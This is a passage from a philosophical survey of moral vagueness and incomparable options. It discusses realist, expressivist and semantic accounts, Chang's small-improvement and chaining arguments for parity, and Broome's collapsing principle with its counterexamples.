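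The other explanation is conceptual role semantics, which holds that a word gets its reference from its role in reasoning. According to the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood, "better" refers to whatever relation makes it correct to go from "It is better for me to do A than B" to preferring A to B. Two communities that reason with the word the same way refer to the same relation, even if they apply the word to different cases.

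Vagueness could enter this account through the rules of reasoning that define "better" or through the relation that makes those rules correct. It might be unsettled, for example, whether the rules take account of our ignorance about the consequences. But choosing between rules would not settle how many lives must be saved for amputating an arm to be better than refusing, so it must be unsettled which relation makes the rules correct. Schoenfield argues that a perfect language would have a word for that relation, and that the word would be vague too if it is unsettled which relation that is. On this account, vagueness in the world explains vagueness in language.

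### Several exact properties and one word

Sud accepts that moral words are stable and uses conceptual role semantics to explain how the vagueness can still lie only in the words. In Sud's version, "wrong" refers to whatever property makes it most rational to go from "That act is wrong" to blaming the person who did it. This step would be less rational if "wrong" referred to being disapproved of by Donald Trump, so the word does not refer to that property.

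Under reference magnetism, a property's naturalness can outweigh usage, but usage can still break a tie between equally natural properties. In Sud's account, the reference of "wrong" depends only on the word's role in reasoning, not on the acts to which people apply it. Twin communities share that role, so their differences over particular acts cannot break a tie between candidate properties.

To see how a tie might arise, suppose there are two exact properties, wrong₁ and wrong₂, and that amputating a bystander's arm to save five people has the first but not the second. Sud finds it incredible that it is definitely more rational to blame people for acts with one of these properties than for acts with the other. Both properties may make blame equally rational, or "blame" and "rational" may themselves be vague, so that it is unsettled which property makes blame more rational. Either way, "wrong"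 has more than one candidate for its reference without anything in the world being vague.

Sud also argues that Schoenfield's test for vagueness in the world is too easy to pass. Suppose we introduce the words "elecuark" and "quarton" and stipulate that one refers to being an electron and the other to being a quark, without saying which is which. Both words refer to fundamental properties, and "This particle is an elecuark" may be indeterminate, but nobody would conclude that physics is vague. The test should therefore consider only languages whose words have definite references. One such language could pair one word with wrong₁ and another with wrong₂, even if no human could learn to speak it. Conceptual role semantics explains how English words get their references, but the words of an artificial language need not get theirs the same way.

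I think this reply succeeds against the fifth step of Schoenfield's argument. Imagining a perfect language was meant to remove the contribution of language, and a language with unsettled references does not do that. But the reply works only if there are a great many exact moral properties for the artificial words to refer to. A realist who blames language for moral vagueness must believe in wrong₁, wrong₂ and so on, which differ by extremely small amounts.

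Sud acknowledges this and describes two ways of accepting it. The exact properties might all be fundamental, or they might follow from a few fundamental moral properties in a moral theory nobody has discovered yet, much as countless exact conditions of the scalp follow from a few physical properties. Sud admits that neither option may seem attractive, but says that any realist who attributes the vagueness to language needs one of them, whether or not moral words are stable. So the stability of moral words creates no extra difficulty. This also matters outside ethics, because "conscious" and "person" seem both stable and vague too. If that combination required vagueness in the world, consciousness and personhood themselves would be vague.

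A realist may still object that even if Darryl knows that 33 seconds has one exact property of permissibility and lacks another, he can wonder which of the two should govern what he does. One possible reply is Sud's suggestion that each exact property could call for a slightly different response, so that wrong₂ acts deserve very slightly more blame than acts that are only wrong₁. A reflector using the exact words would then know how much blame each act deserved and would lose nothing by giving up "wrong". This helps someone judging Darryl more than it helps Darryl, who has to decide whether to look up.

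### Letting the reference shift

Wen (2024), in *Towards a Realist Shifty Semantic Account of Moral Vagueness*, defends a semantic account differently, accepting that "permissible" shifts its reference but denying that this has absurd results. The defense draws on an objection by the philosopher Abasnezhad. Cheryl's survey settles her question only if usage completely determines what a word refers to, but usage might be just one influence among several. Wen compares it to human influence on global warming, to which people contribute without controlling how far temperatures rise.

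Wen adapts the philosopher Gareth Evans's account of names. "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland and now refers to an island, apparently because Marco Polo misunderstood a report from sailors. Nobody decided on the change. According to Evans, speakers build up a stock of descriptions linked to a name, and the name refers to their main source, so its reference can change as new descriptions accumulate. Wen thinks the reference of "permissible" can change in a similar way as people apply it to new cases. At any given time, a claim that is true on only some sharpenings has no truth value.

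This weakens the survey objection but does not remove it. On Wen's account, usage data should still give Cheryl some evidence about her question even if they cannot settle it, and Schoenfield's complaint was that such data are the wrong kind of evidence for a moral question. Wen also allows that the descriptions linked to a moral word might fit nothing, and welcomes this as another way for a claim to lack a truth value. But if "permissible" referred to nothing, even clear cases such as "Darryl may look away for one second" would lack a truth value.

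Wen concedes that robust realists will probably find the account hard to accept, and recommends it mainly to minimal realists. For a minimal realist, "It is a fact that genocide is wrong" means no more than "Genocide is wrong", so moral facts need no special place in the structure of the world. Wen admits that this is compatible with the view that moral facts depend on our minds. The account also does not refute Schoenfield's conditional, since that was a claim about robust realism.

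### A dilemma for non-naturalists

Constantinescu uses moral vagueness against a narrower group, the non-naturalists, who think that moral properties are real but cannot be reduced to natural ones. Critics of realism ask why moral disagreements last so long if there are facts to discover. Two non-naturalists, Russ Shafer-Landau and Derek Parfit, have appealed to vagueness in reply, saying that some moral questions may have no determinate answer. Constantinescu argues that non-naturalists cannot use this reply, because their view faces problems whether they take moral properties to be vague or exact.

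On one account of vague properties, speakers' judgements decide the borderline cases. If permissibility were vague in this way, part of morality would depend on what people judge. Another account compares vague properties to colours. An exact property is like a single point on a colour chart, while a vague property such as blue covers a range of points with no exact boundaries. Something is blue if it has any one of the shades in that range. Constantinescu argues that impermissibility would then be a long list of alternatives, since one act is impermissible because it breaks a promise, another because it causes harm and another because it deceives. If the items on the list are natural properties, impermissibility seems to reduce to them, which a naturalist can accept but a non-naturalist cannot.

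If the properties on the list are exact and non-natural, the non-naturalist is left with the same many, nearly identical moral properties that Sud's realist needs. Constantinescu does not see how a non-naturalist could explain why moral reality has such an odd structure. The non-naturalist could instead say that only one of the exact properties is real permissibility, but then there would again be hidden cut-offs and unknowable duties.

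The dilemma's case against exact moral properties is stronger than its case against vague ones. The list of shades for "blue" has no definite end, so it is as vague as the word, and writing it out does not explain the vagueness in exact terms. The variety of reasons why acts are impermissible also has little to do with vagueness. An exact moral code could forbid both breaking promises and causing harm, and we could still ask what the forbidden acts had in common. So a non-naturalist who follows Schoenfield in accepting vague moral properties has a strange view, but Constantinescu has not shown that it is impossible.

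### Borderline judgements without moral facts

Constantinescu thinks that theorists who explain moral properties by our attitudes can deal with vagueness more easily. In a borderline case we feel the force of considerations on both sides, and this ambivalence would explain why it seems wrong to settle the matter by decree. But these theorists first have to say what a borderline moral judgement is. Expressivists hold that calling an act wrong expresses an attitude, such as disapproval or a plan to avoid the act, rather than describes a moral feature of the act. Mildly disapproving of an act is not the same as thinking it borderline wrong, because an act can be clearly but only slightly wrong. Being unsure is not enough either, since someone who is unsure how much cash is in their wallet does not think the amount is vague.

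*Expressivism and Moral Vagueness* (Gamester, 2025) explains why the usual theories of vagueness offer expressivists little help. Nearly all of these theories say that borderline sentences differ from clear ones in some way related to truth. But many expressivists hold that calling "Lying is wrong" true is simply saying that lying is wrong. If "Looking away for 33 seconds is wrong" were neither true nor false, it would not be true, so looking away for 33 seconds would not be wrong. The sentence would then be false, which contradicts the assumption that it is neither. Degrees of truth don't help either, because calling the sentence half true would be saying that looking away is half wrong, and Darryl's question is whether it is wrong at all.

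Gamester's solution starts instead with what people think when they judge a moral question indeterminate. Someone who thinks Darryl's question is indeterminate believes that, given the correct moral principles, no further fact about the park or the child would warrant a verdict either way. The voter who cannot remember making a promise, by contrast, thinks only that a fact is missing. The belief that a moral question is indeterminate is itself a moral judgement, so expressivists can understand it however they understand other moral judgements.

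Gamester then proposes a theory of when a moral question is indeterminate. People can improve their moral outlook by their own standards, for example by learning more facts or removing inconsistencies. A voter might choose one candidate after reading the policies, switch to a second after noticing a contradiction in their own politics, and switch to a third after learning about foreign affairs. A verdict is stable if it would survive every further change that the person would count as an improvement. On this theory, a moral claim is determinately correct when it is the only stable verdict that any reasonable inquirer could reach. A question is indeterminate when inquirers could reach no stable verdict, or when some could reach one stable verdict and others the opposite.

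The second kind of indeterminacy can arise without a series of small steps. If one reasonable person would always come back to the view that Sartre's student should stay, and another to the view that he should go, the student's question is indeterminate. But if people ought to give up their verdicts on questions they recognize as indeterminate, neither verdict was stable, and both people would end up with none.

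This theory connects indeterminacy to reflection much more closely than realism does. For a realist, failing to reach a verdict after long reflection is at most evidence that there is no answer. On Gamester's theory, a moral question has a determinate answer only if reasonable people could reach it by improving their outlooks. The theory does not assume that this improvement ever ends, since a verdict can be stable even if the rest of someone's outlook keeps changing.

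The main weakness is the word "reasonable", which Gamester deliberately leaves open. If many starting points count as reasonable, there could be a great deal of permanent disagreement, and therefore of indeterminacy. Gamester suggests that if the theory makes too many questions indeterminate, we should count fewer outlooks as reasonable. But people with different moral outlooks will disagree about which ones to exclude, so they may also disagree about which questions have answers. Realists will also object that an answer might exist even if nobody could reach it. Gamester replies that it is hard to see what reason we could have to believe in such an answer in any particular case.

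Suppose Darryl knows every non-moral fact and has reflected for as long as he needs. The views differ about which moral questions would remain open for him, and about whether new words with exact meanings would help settle them.

| View | Source of the vagueness | What stays open after ideal reflection | Would exact words help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust realism with vague moral properties (Schoenfield) | Morality itself | Whether 33 seconds is permissible, since there is no fact to find | No |
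| Robust realism with many exact moral properties (Sud) | The word "permissible" | Whether "permissible" covers 33 seconds, though every exact question has an answer | Yes, but Darryl may not know which exact property to follow |
| Minimal realism with shifting reference (Wen) | The word "permissible" | Borderline claims, which have no truth value unless the reference shifts | Yes, but they would not tell Darryl what "permissible" covers |
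| Naturalist realism with vague properties (Constantinescu) | A moral property that covers a range of natural ones | Where the range ends | They would describe the act completely, but not show where the range ends |
| Realism with hidden cut-offs (*Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*) | Limits on human knowledge | Possibly which answer is right, though there is one | No, since the existing word already has an exact boundary |
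| Expressivism (Gamester) | A lack of warrant for either verdict | Questions on which reasonable people reach no stable verdict, or opposite ones | Only if they led all reasonable people to the same stable verdict |

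## Thought experiments about options that cannot be ranked

The cases in a sorites series usually differ in a single quantity, such as seconds or lives, but the two courses open to Sartre's student differ in kind. He can't work out by counting how much his mother's comfort matters against a small chance of helping to free France. Some philosophers think that options like his have no ranking, and argue for this by imagining a slight improvement to one of them. Suppose the student hears that the risk of getting stuck in a Spanish camp is a little lower than he thought. Going is now slightly better than it was, but that would hardly settle which course is better. If the two had been exactly equally good before, the improvement should have made going the better one.

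### No common unit and no ranking

Philosophers use "incommensurable" for two things. One is the lack of a common unit. Chang, in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a collection on the subject, traces this idea to the Pythagoreans, who discovered that no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a regular pentagon. But the diagonal is longer than the side, so two things can be ranked even if they lack a common unit. Similarly, Chang points out that one act can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units.

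Some options cannot be ranked at all, with or without units. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of someone who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and they do not seem equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls options "incommensurable" only if neither is better and they are not equally good. "Incommensurate" is a broader term that also covers options whose ranking is only vague. If it is definitely false that either option is better and definitely false that they are equally good, the options are hard incommensurate.

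Incomparability is a stronger condition. Two options are incomparable if no positive relation of value holds between them. A positive relation, such as "better than" or "as cruel as", describes how two things compare. "Not better than" isn't positive, because it only rules out one way they might compare.

Some supposed examples of incomparability disappear once we specify the respect in which we are comparing the two things. Apples and oranges, the proverbial example, can be compared by how well they prevent scurvy, and oranges are better. Other comparisons fail because the respect does not apply, as when someone asks whether the number four is tastier than the colour blue. Raz's careers have neither problem, because we can ask which is better as a career, even if that phrase only stands for a list of considerations such as salary, interest, colleagues and time for family.

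### The small-improvement argument

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, compares a career in corporate law (A), a career in philosophy (B) and the same legal career with an extra $1,000 in salary (A+). The argument runs as follows:

1. A is not better than B, and B is not better than A.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B.
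5. So A and B are not equally good (from 2, 3 and 4).
6. So neither is better, and they are not equally good (from 1 and 5).

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Hardly anyone would deny that a career is better with more money than with less, and the fourth premise seems to be part of what "equally good" means. But when people consider the better-paid legal career, they notice that it does not *seem* better than the philosophical one, while the argument needs the stronger claim that it *is* not better. The first premise relies on the same step from how things seem to how they are.

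Chang named the argument and credits Ronald de Sousa with introducing it in 1974. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, in 1954 Leonard Savage hinted at an earlier version about preferences, and in 1958 Duncan Luce published one that he attributed to Howard Raiffa. De Sousa's version was also about preferences, but Raz applied the argument to judgements of value, and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied it to the strength of moral requirements, the form relevant to Sartre's student.

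The conclusion is that one career is neither better than the other, nor worse, nor equally good. To infer that the careers are incomparable, we also need what Chang calls the Trichotomy Thesis, the claim that one of these three relations holds between any two comparable things.

### Incomparability, parity or a hidden ranking

Raz accepts the premises and the Trichotomy Thesis, and concludes that the two careers are incomparable. On this reading, no affirmative statement about how they compare overall is true.

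Chang accepts the premises but rejects the thesis. To show that the thesis is a real claim and not just a definition, Chang imagines people who recognise only "better" and "worse" and who call two things incomparable whenever neither is better. These people have overlooked equality, and philosophers who recognise only "better", "worse" and "equal" may likewise have overlooked a fourth relation, parity. The difference between parity and incomparability matters because, in Chang's view, a choice between two options can be justified only if they are comparable. If the student's options are on a par, reason may still be able to guide him.

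Derek Parfit had earlier suggested something similar. In his example, a novelist and a poet compete for a literary prize, and neither is worse than the other. A second poet is slightly better than the first, but need not be better than the novelist. Parfit called the novelist and the first poet roughly equal, and denied that this roughness came from vague concepts or ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him describing it as "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts".

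Someone who believes in a hidden ranking rejects the first premise, the third or both. One career is better, or the two are exactly equal, and we can't tell which. Epistemicism about vagueness would explain why we can't. If "better career" has an exact boundary that nobody can find, then as the lawyer's salary rises, law overtakes philosophy at some exact point. An extra $1,000 will usually leave the legal career on the same side of that point, so it doesn't help us decide, even though the careers were ranked all along. An epistemicist could still believe that the ranking has a gap with hidden edges, but once hidden boundaries explain why we hesitate, our hesitation is no longer a reason to believe in the gap.

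A different argument against gaps comes from language. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, observe that we can reason with comparatives we don't understand. If someone invents the word "glof" and tells us truly that John is glofer than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred, we know that John is glofer than Fred. They argue that the general logic of comparatives also includes the principle that if it makes sense to assess two things for how good they are, then one is at least as good as the other. This would rule out parity as well as incomparability, since neither of two options on a par is at least as good as the other. But it would not show that the ranking is hidden, because the principle could also be true if the ranking were vague.

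Some arguments against incomparability use the principle that if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better. If "good career" has an exact but hidden boundary, this principle implies that a legal career just above it is better than a musical career just below it, however different the two are. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) replies to these arguments and defends the possibility of incomparability.

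### Cases that seem to leave no room for ignorance

Chang answers the hidden-ranking view with a case in which ignorance seems impossible. Someone tastes a sharp, pungent cup of coffee and a soothing, fragrant cup of tea, and judges that neither tastes better. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. This person doesn't seem to be missing any fact that would rank the coffee and the first tea, because they have tasted both and the question is only which tastes better to them.

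Jeff McMahan suggested that the drinker's memory of the coffee might fade before they tasted the tea, as had happened to him with whiskeys. In response, Chang replaced the drinks with two dresses hanging side by side.

Andersson (2017), in *How It All Relates*, raises a more general objection using a series of drinks in which each is indistinguishable from the next, but the first and last taste different. If the drinker's judgements determine how good each drink tastes, every drink tastes exactly as good as the next, so the first should taste exactly as good as the last. That may be false. So either "tastes as good to me" does not work like ordinary relations of value, or differences too small to notice can affect how good a drink tastes, and the drinker can be wrong about it. Chang grants that people can misjudge imperceptible differences but points out that coffee and tea taste obviously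 different. Andersson replies that they may also differ in ways nobody can taste.

It is hard to see how an undetectable feature could make coffee taste better to someone who notices no improvement, so Chang may be right about the drinks. But this would not help much with moral questions, because the student does not have the same authority over which of his duties is stronger as he has over which drink he likes.

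Another of Chang's examples is closer to his position. A philosophy department's committee must decide which of two candidates, Aye and Bea, has shown more philosophical talent in her writing. Its members read everything, consult experts around the world and conclude that neither has shown more. According to Chang, they have positive evidence for this conclusion, and anyone who thinks they are wrong has to explain why careful people keep making the same mistake. An epistemicist can explain the mistake by saying that the members cannot detect the boundary of "more talented" however carefully they read.

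Chang also has a version that does not depend on a judgement about any particular pair. It varies the salary of a legal career one dollar at a time, from a level at which the career is clearly worse than one in philosophy to a level at which it is clearly better. Suppose that a single dollar can never turn a worse career into a better one. Then at some salary in between, the legal career must be neither worse nor better. The two careers cannot be exactly equal at that salary, because fifty cents less would then make the legal career worse and fifty cents more would make it better, so a single dollar would turn a worse career into a better one.

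This proof is valid, but its supposition sounds like the claim that one more second can never make a diversion impermissible. Chang points out that repeating the claim about seconds leads to an absurd conclusion, while the claim about dollars never implies that no salary could make law the better career. She still allows that the argument may seem valid only because "better" is vague.

### Whether the ranking is only vague

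In *The small improvement argument*, Espinoza (2008) objects that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy caused by vague comparatives. To see why, suppose that only salary and meaning matter in a career. Law scores 8 for salary and 4 for meaning, and philosophy scores 4 for salary and 8 for meaning. A small rise takes the lawyer's salary score to 8.1. Suppose also that "better career" has three sharpenings, which give salary 40, 50 or 60 per cent of the weight and give meaning the rest.

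| Weight on salary | Law | Law with the rise | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 5.60 | 5.64 | 6.40 |
| 50 per cent | 6.00 | 6.05 | 6.00 |
| 60 per cent | 6.40 | 6.46 | 5.60 |

Law with the rise is better than law without it on every sharpening, so the second premise is definitely true. Whether law is better than philosophy is indeterminate, with or without the rise. People considering these careers would hesitate exactly where Raz and Chang expect them to. But on every sharpening law is either better than philosophy, worse or equally good, and at least one of the argument's premises is false. If salary has 40 per cent of the weight, the first premise fails because philosophy is better. At 50 per cent, the third fails because the two careers are tied and the rise makes law better. At 60 per cent, both premises fail. Law would be definitely better only if the lawyer's salary score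 exceeded 10.

A defender of the argument can reply that the mere possibility of vagueness does not make any premise untrue. The argument still works if "better" could be vague but is not vague when applied to these two careers. A critic must therefore claim that the comparisons we find hard really are indeterminate, or at least challenge the defender to show that they are not. Chang answers that challenge with two arguments.

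One argument appeals to how the cases strike us. If Herbert is borderline bald, we are about as willing to call him bald as to call him not bald. But after studying Aye and Bea, we are inclined to say that Aye is not more talented than Bea, and not inclined to say that she is. Andersson replies with an example from the philosopher Ryan Wasserman that he regards as a standard case of vagueness. Harry has slightly more hair than Curly, but Curly's is spread more evenly. Most people would say that Harry is not balder than Curly and would hesitate to say that he is, which is the same pattern Chang finds with Aye and Bea. Wlodek Rabinowicz suggested to Andersson that Harry and Curly might also be on a par, but Andersson thinks this would mean that philosophers have long misdescribed many ordinary cases of vagueness. Johan Gustafsson, whom Andersson quotes, adds that our willingness to use a word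 can vary even among its borderline cases, so it need not be evenly balanced in any of them.

Chang's other argument is that we may settle a borderline case arbitrarily, but not a hard comparison. Suppose Herbert is borderline bald, and Jack has to put him in a pile marked "bald" or one marked "not bald", where nothing depends on which he picks. Jack may flip a coin, and if Jill sorts Herbert the other way, they have no real disagreement. But suppose they have to decide whether keeping a certain promise is morally better than bringing about great happiness. They could not properly decide by flipping a coin, and if they answered differently, they could argue about who was right. Chang concludes that hard comparisons are not borderline cases.

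Andersson suspects that we refuse to flip a coin because the question matters, or because we think there may be an answer we have missed. If we knew that there was no fact about which act was better, we might be more willing to flip it. But Darryl's question would also fail Chang's test. The question of whether he may look away for 33 seconds belongs to an ordinary sorites series, yet settling it by stipulation seems wrong. Resistance to stipulation may therefore be typical of moral questions in general. Chang considers a similar reply and says that anyone who believes in that kind of vagueness must give a new account of it. Schoenfield's later view that morality itself is vague is one candidate.

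### The chaining argument for parity

Suppose that Chang is right so far and that some pairs are cases of hard incommensurateness. Raz would call them incomparable. To show that some of them are comparable after all, Chang turns to the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo and invents a terrible sculptor called Talentlessi:

1. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative, and they are not equally creative.
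2. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because he is far more creative.
3. A chain of possible sculptors leads from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, and each differs from the next only slightly and in only one respect.
4. Between two very different things, a small difference in one respect cannot produce incomparability where there was comparability before.
5. So Mozart is comparable with the second sculptor in the chain, and the third, and eventually Michelangelo.
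6. Since none of the three familiar relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, a fourth must hold.

The second step shows that things can be comparable even when they are valuable in very different ways. The comparison is easy when the sculptor is bad, although music and sculpture are no more alike. Sartre's student would also find his choice easy if going to England were certain to achieve nothing.

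The fourth step, which Chang calls the Small Unidimensional Difference Principle, has exceptions. Some economists held that we cannot weigh one person's well-being against another's. On this view, we can call one outcome better than another only if someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off. Suppose two people have 10 and 9 units of well-being in one outcome, and 9 and 10 in another. Each outcome is better for one person and worse for the other, so the outcomes are incomparable. If we raise the first person's well-being in the second outcome from 9 to 10, that outcome becomes better than the first, so a small change in one respect has made incomparable outcomes comparable. Chang therefore limits the principle to comparisons in which we balance one respect against another. Andersson takes the exception as a warning about the intuition behind the principle, because that intuition seemed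 just as convincing before we noticed that the principle needed a limit.

Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that the chain is probably a sorites, like the argument that a millionaire is not rich because one more pound never makes anyone rich. Chang had tried to rule out vagueness by arguing that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case of "more creative". Elson replies that the vagueness may be in "comparable with Mozart". Michelangelo could be definitely incomparable with Mozart and Talentlessi definitely comparable, with borderline cases between them. The principle would then seem true for the same reason as the claim about one more pound. Chang suggests that "comparable" is not vague, because things are either comparable or not, never more or less so, but concedes that this may not be decisive.

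Suppose instead that "comparable with Mozart" has an exact boundary. Then some sculptor in the chain is comparable with Mozart while a neighbouring one is not. Chang's principle rules this out, so anyone who believes in the boundary will reject the principle from the start. Elson concludes that the chain is useless either way. If the boundary is vague, the reasoning is unreliable, and if it is exact, the argument depends entirely on defending the principle.

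Andersson argues more directly that the principle begs the question. Any difference between two things, however large, seems to consist of many small differences, each in one respect. Mozart is comparable with himself. If no small difference ever produces incomparability, we can change Mozart step by step into anyone, including Michelangelo, and the original Mozart will still be comparable with the result, so the argument doesn't need Talentlessi. Chang could object that the principle covers only very different things, so it doesn't apply to Mozart and someone almost exactly like him. Andersson answers that if small differences cannot make very different things incomparable, they surely cannot make similar things incomparable.

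Neither critic shows that parity does not exist, and Elson admits that he has not even proved that the chain is a sorites. We know that something is wrong with the argument about pounds because a millionaire is obviously rich. But Chang's chain has a clear case at only one end, since it is not obvious that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable.

### Telling the explanations apart

The small-improvement test separates a recognisable tie from the other possibilities. If we could see that two options were exactly equal, we could also see that improving either one would make it better than the other. So if we still hesitate after one is improved, the options were not recognisably tied. We would hesitate in the same way if they were incomparable or on a par, or if their ranking were hidden or vague.

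Larger improvements would not distinguish incomparability from vagueness either. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* considers versions of the argument with huge improvements, and allows for options that combine a good feature with a bad one and are not good, bad or even fairly neutral overall. But a ranking can stay vague even after a huge improvement if its sharpenings differ enough. If one sharpening of "better career" gave salary only 10 per cent of the weight, the lawyer's salary score would have to rise from 8 to more than 40 before law was definitely better.

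People's verdicts might be better evidence if they felt sure that the improved option was not better, rather than just unable to say that it was. Chang finds that confidence in the committee's verdict on Aye and Bea, while Andersson finds no clear difference between such verdicts and what we say about Harry and Curly. Even a confident verdict could be wrong if there is a hidden ranking. Choosing between parity and incomparability is harder still. Both views deny that any of the three familiar relations holds, and we would also expect the intuition about small differences that favours parity if "comparable" were vague. If the student knew everything about the war and his mother and still hesitated after learning of the safer crossing, he could rule out a tie that he was able to recognise. He could not tell from his hesitation whether "neither is better" was true, whether one course was better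 in a way he could not detect, or whether there was no fact about which was better.

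## Formal arguments over whether unranked options are vague cases

Hesitating over one pair of options does not show whether their ranking is vague or whether they definitely have none, so some philosophers look at a range of comparisons. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome (2022) takes the choice facing Sartre's student, keeps the option of staying in France as Sartre described it, and varies the option of leaving. The versions of leaving run from a crossing so dangerous that staying is definitely better to one so easy that leaving is definitely better. For some versions in between, neither option is definitely better. Broome argues that these are all borderline cases of "better", and that we should give up the idea of hard incommensurateness, in which it is definite that neither option is better and that they are not equal.

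### Where the two borderlines fall

It can be vague whether leaving is better than staying, and also whether staying is better than leaving. Each question has its own zone of borderline cases, and the two zones need not cover the same versions of leaving. Suppose the versions differ only in the student's chance of reaching England.

| Pattern | Borderline cases of "leaving is better" | Borderline cases of "staying is better" | If his chance is 50 per cent |
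|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 40 to 60 per cent | 40 to 60 per cent | It is unsettled which is better |
| Overlapping | 45 to 65 per cent | 35 to 55 per cent | It is unsettled whether leaving is better, staying is better or neither is |
| Gap | 60 to 70 per cent | 30 to 40 per cent | Definitely neither is better |

In the matching pattern, every sharpening of "better" has a single line somewhere between 40 and 60 per cent, and leaving is better above it while staying is better below it. In the overlapping pattern, some sharpenings have two lines with a gap between them where neither option is better, but no version of leaving falls in that gap on every sharpening.

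In the gap pattern, the versions between 40 and 60 per cent fall in the space on every sharpening. A 50 per cent crossing is definitely neither better nor worse than staying. The two are not equally good either, because a 51 per cent crossing would be better than a 50 per cent one but still not better than staying. So hard incommensurateness is the gap, and both Raz's incomparability and Chang's parity require such a gap.

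The same patterns can occur with any comparative. Broome first describes them for "redder", comparing a reddish orange with colours that range from pure red to bluish purple. If something about comparatives in general ruled out gaps, we could conclude that values have none without first settling any question about value.

### The collapsing principle

Suppose the gap pattern is correct and the student's chance of reaching England is 65 per cent. Staying is definitely not better than leaving, but it is unsettled whether leaving is better than staying. Leaving has a higher standing in the comparison, and it is puzzling that this isn't enough to make it definitely better. In the 1990s Broome turned the puzzle into a general rule, the collapsing principle:

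If X is definitely not better than Y, but Y is not definitely not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X.

If D means "definitely", ¬ means "not" and > means "better than", the principle is that D¬(X > Y) and ¬D¬(Y > X) together imply D(Y > X). We can replace "better" with any other comparative. The argument against a gap runs as follows:

1. At 65 per cent, staying is definitely not better than leaving, because 65 is above the whole borderline of "staying is better".
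2. Leaving is not definitely not better than staying, because 65 is inside the borderline of "leaving is better".
3. So leaving is definitely better than staying, by the collapsing principle.
4. But a borderline case of "leaving is better" is not a case in which leaving is definitely better, which contradicts step 3.

The same reasoning applies at 60 per cent in the overlapping pattern, so only the matching pattern is left. It is hard to believe that the gap has exact edges, and therefore no borderline cases, though it could survive if it did. In *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, Elson compares a job in philosophy with banking jobs that pay from $10,000 to $1 million a year, and agrees with Broome that the point where the banking jobs start to be better is bound to be somewhat vague.

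### Large countries and a bronze statue

Erik Carlson offered an early counterexample to the collapsing principle. Alf and Beth are equally good philosophers except that Alf is slightly better at rhetoric, and it is indeterminate whether skill in rhetoric makes someone a better philosopher. Beth is definitely not better than Alf. It is unsettled whether Alf is better than Beth, yet the principle implies that Alf is definitely better. The student's choice could be similar. He wanted to avenge his brother, and it may be unsettled whether revenge counts in favour of going at all. Broome replied that Carlson's example assumes the kind of indefiniteness that the principle denies.

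Elson then found a counterexample in which it is always clear what counts. Elson prefers holidays in large countries, so any large country is better than any that isn't large, and otherwise size makes no difference. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. Suppose the three are equally attractive in every other way.

| Claim | If France counts as large | If France does not count as large | Result |
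|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland is better than France | false | false | definitely false |
| France is better than Ireland | true | false | indeterminate |
| France is better than China | false | false | definitely false |
| China is better than France | false | true | indeterminate |

Ireland is definitely not better than France, but it is not definite that France is not better than Ireland. By the collapsing principle, France is then definitely better than Ireland, which is possible only if France is definitely large. The same reasoning implies that China is definitely better than France, which is possible only if France is definitely not large. Applying the principle to an ordinary borderline case therefore leads to the contradiction that France is both definitely large and definitely not large.

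Broome now accepts that this shows the principle is not always true. He still finds it attractive and thinks it may hold in common cases, so he now treats it as some evidence for the matching pattern rather than proof. He thinks Elson's example works only because of a contrived feature, which is that on every sharpening of "large", all the countries that are not large are exactly as good as one another. He does not know of a more natural property that works this way.

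However, Dorr and colleagues give a counterexample to the collapsing principle that uses the ordinary word "heavier". A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze, without the crown, is definitely not heavier than the statue, and it is unsettled whether the statue is heavier than the original bronze. By the collapsing principle, the statue is definitely heavier. The same reasoning makes the statue definitely lighter than the original bronze and the crown together. The statue would then have to include only some of the crown, which is absurd. The vagueness is in what counts as the statue, not in "heavier", so the principle can fail even when the comparative is exact. Moral comparisons often involve things with unclear boundaries, such as promises and persons, so the principle may fail for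 them in the same way.

Neither counterexample contains a gap, though. Broome points out that the only countries definitely neither better nor worse than France are the same size as France, and they are equally good. The counterexamples remove an obstacle to believing in gaps but give no reason to believe in them.

Carlson, and later Henrik Andersson and Anders Herlitz, observed that a weaker principle avoids Elson's counterexample:

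If X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely at least as good as X.

France is definitely either better than Ireland or equally good, so no contradiction follows. The weaker principle still rules out a gap with vague edges. At 65 per cent, it implies that leaving is definitely either better than staying or equally good. But on some sharpenings that version of leaving falls inside the gap, where it is neither better than staying nor equally good.

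Andersson and Herlitz think the weaker principle is plausible in its own right. Broome doesn't, and thinks nobody has grounds for keeping it once the original has failed. The principle also comes close to assuming what it is supposed to prove. Once we know that leaving isn't worse, the principle allows only that it is better or equally good, but anyone who believes in gaps thinks there is another possibility.

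Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, doubts that vagueness rules out incommensurability and shows how to add vagueness to a formal model that already allows for incommensurability. The model draws on the idea that one thing is better than another if it is fitting to prefer it. Going and staying could then be incommensurable because the student may reasonably prefer either. The boundary between incommensurable and ranked options would be vague if it were unsettled which preferences are reasonable.

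### Degrees of closeness

Broome's other formal argument is that the unclear cases seem to come in degrees. As the crossing gets safer, leaving seems to get steadily closer to being better than staying.

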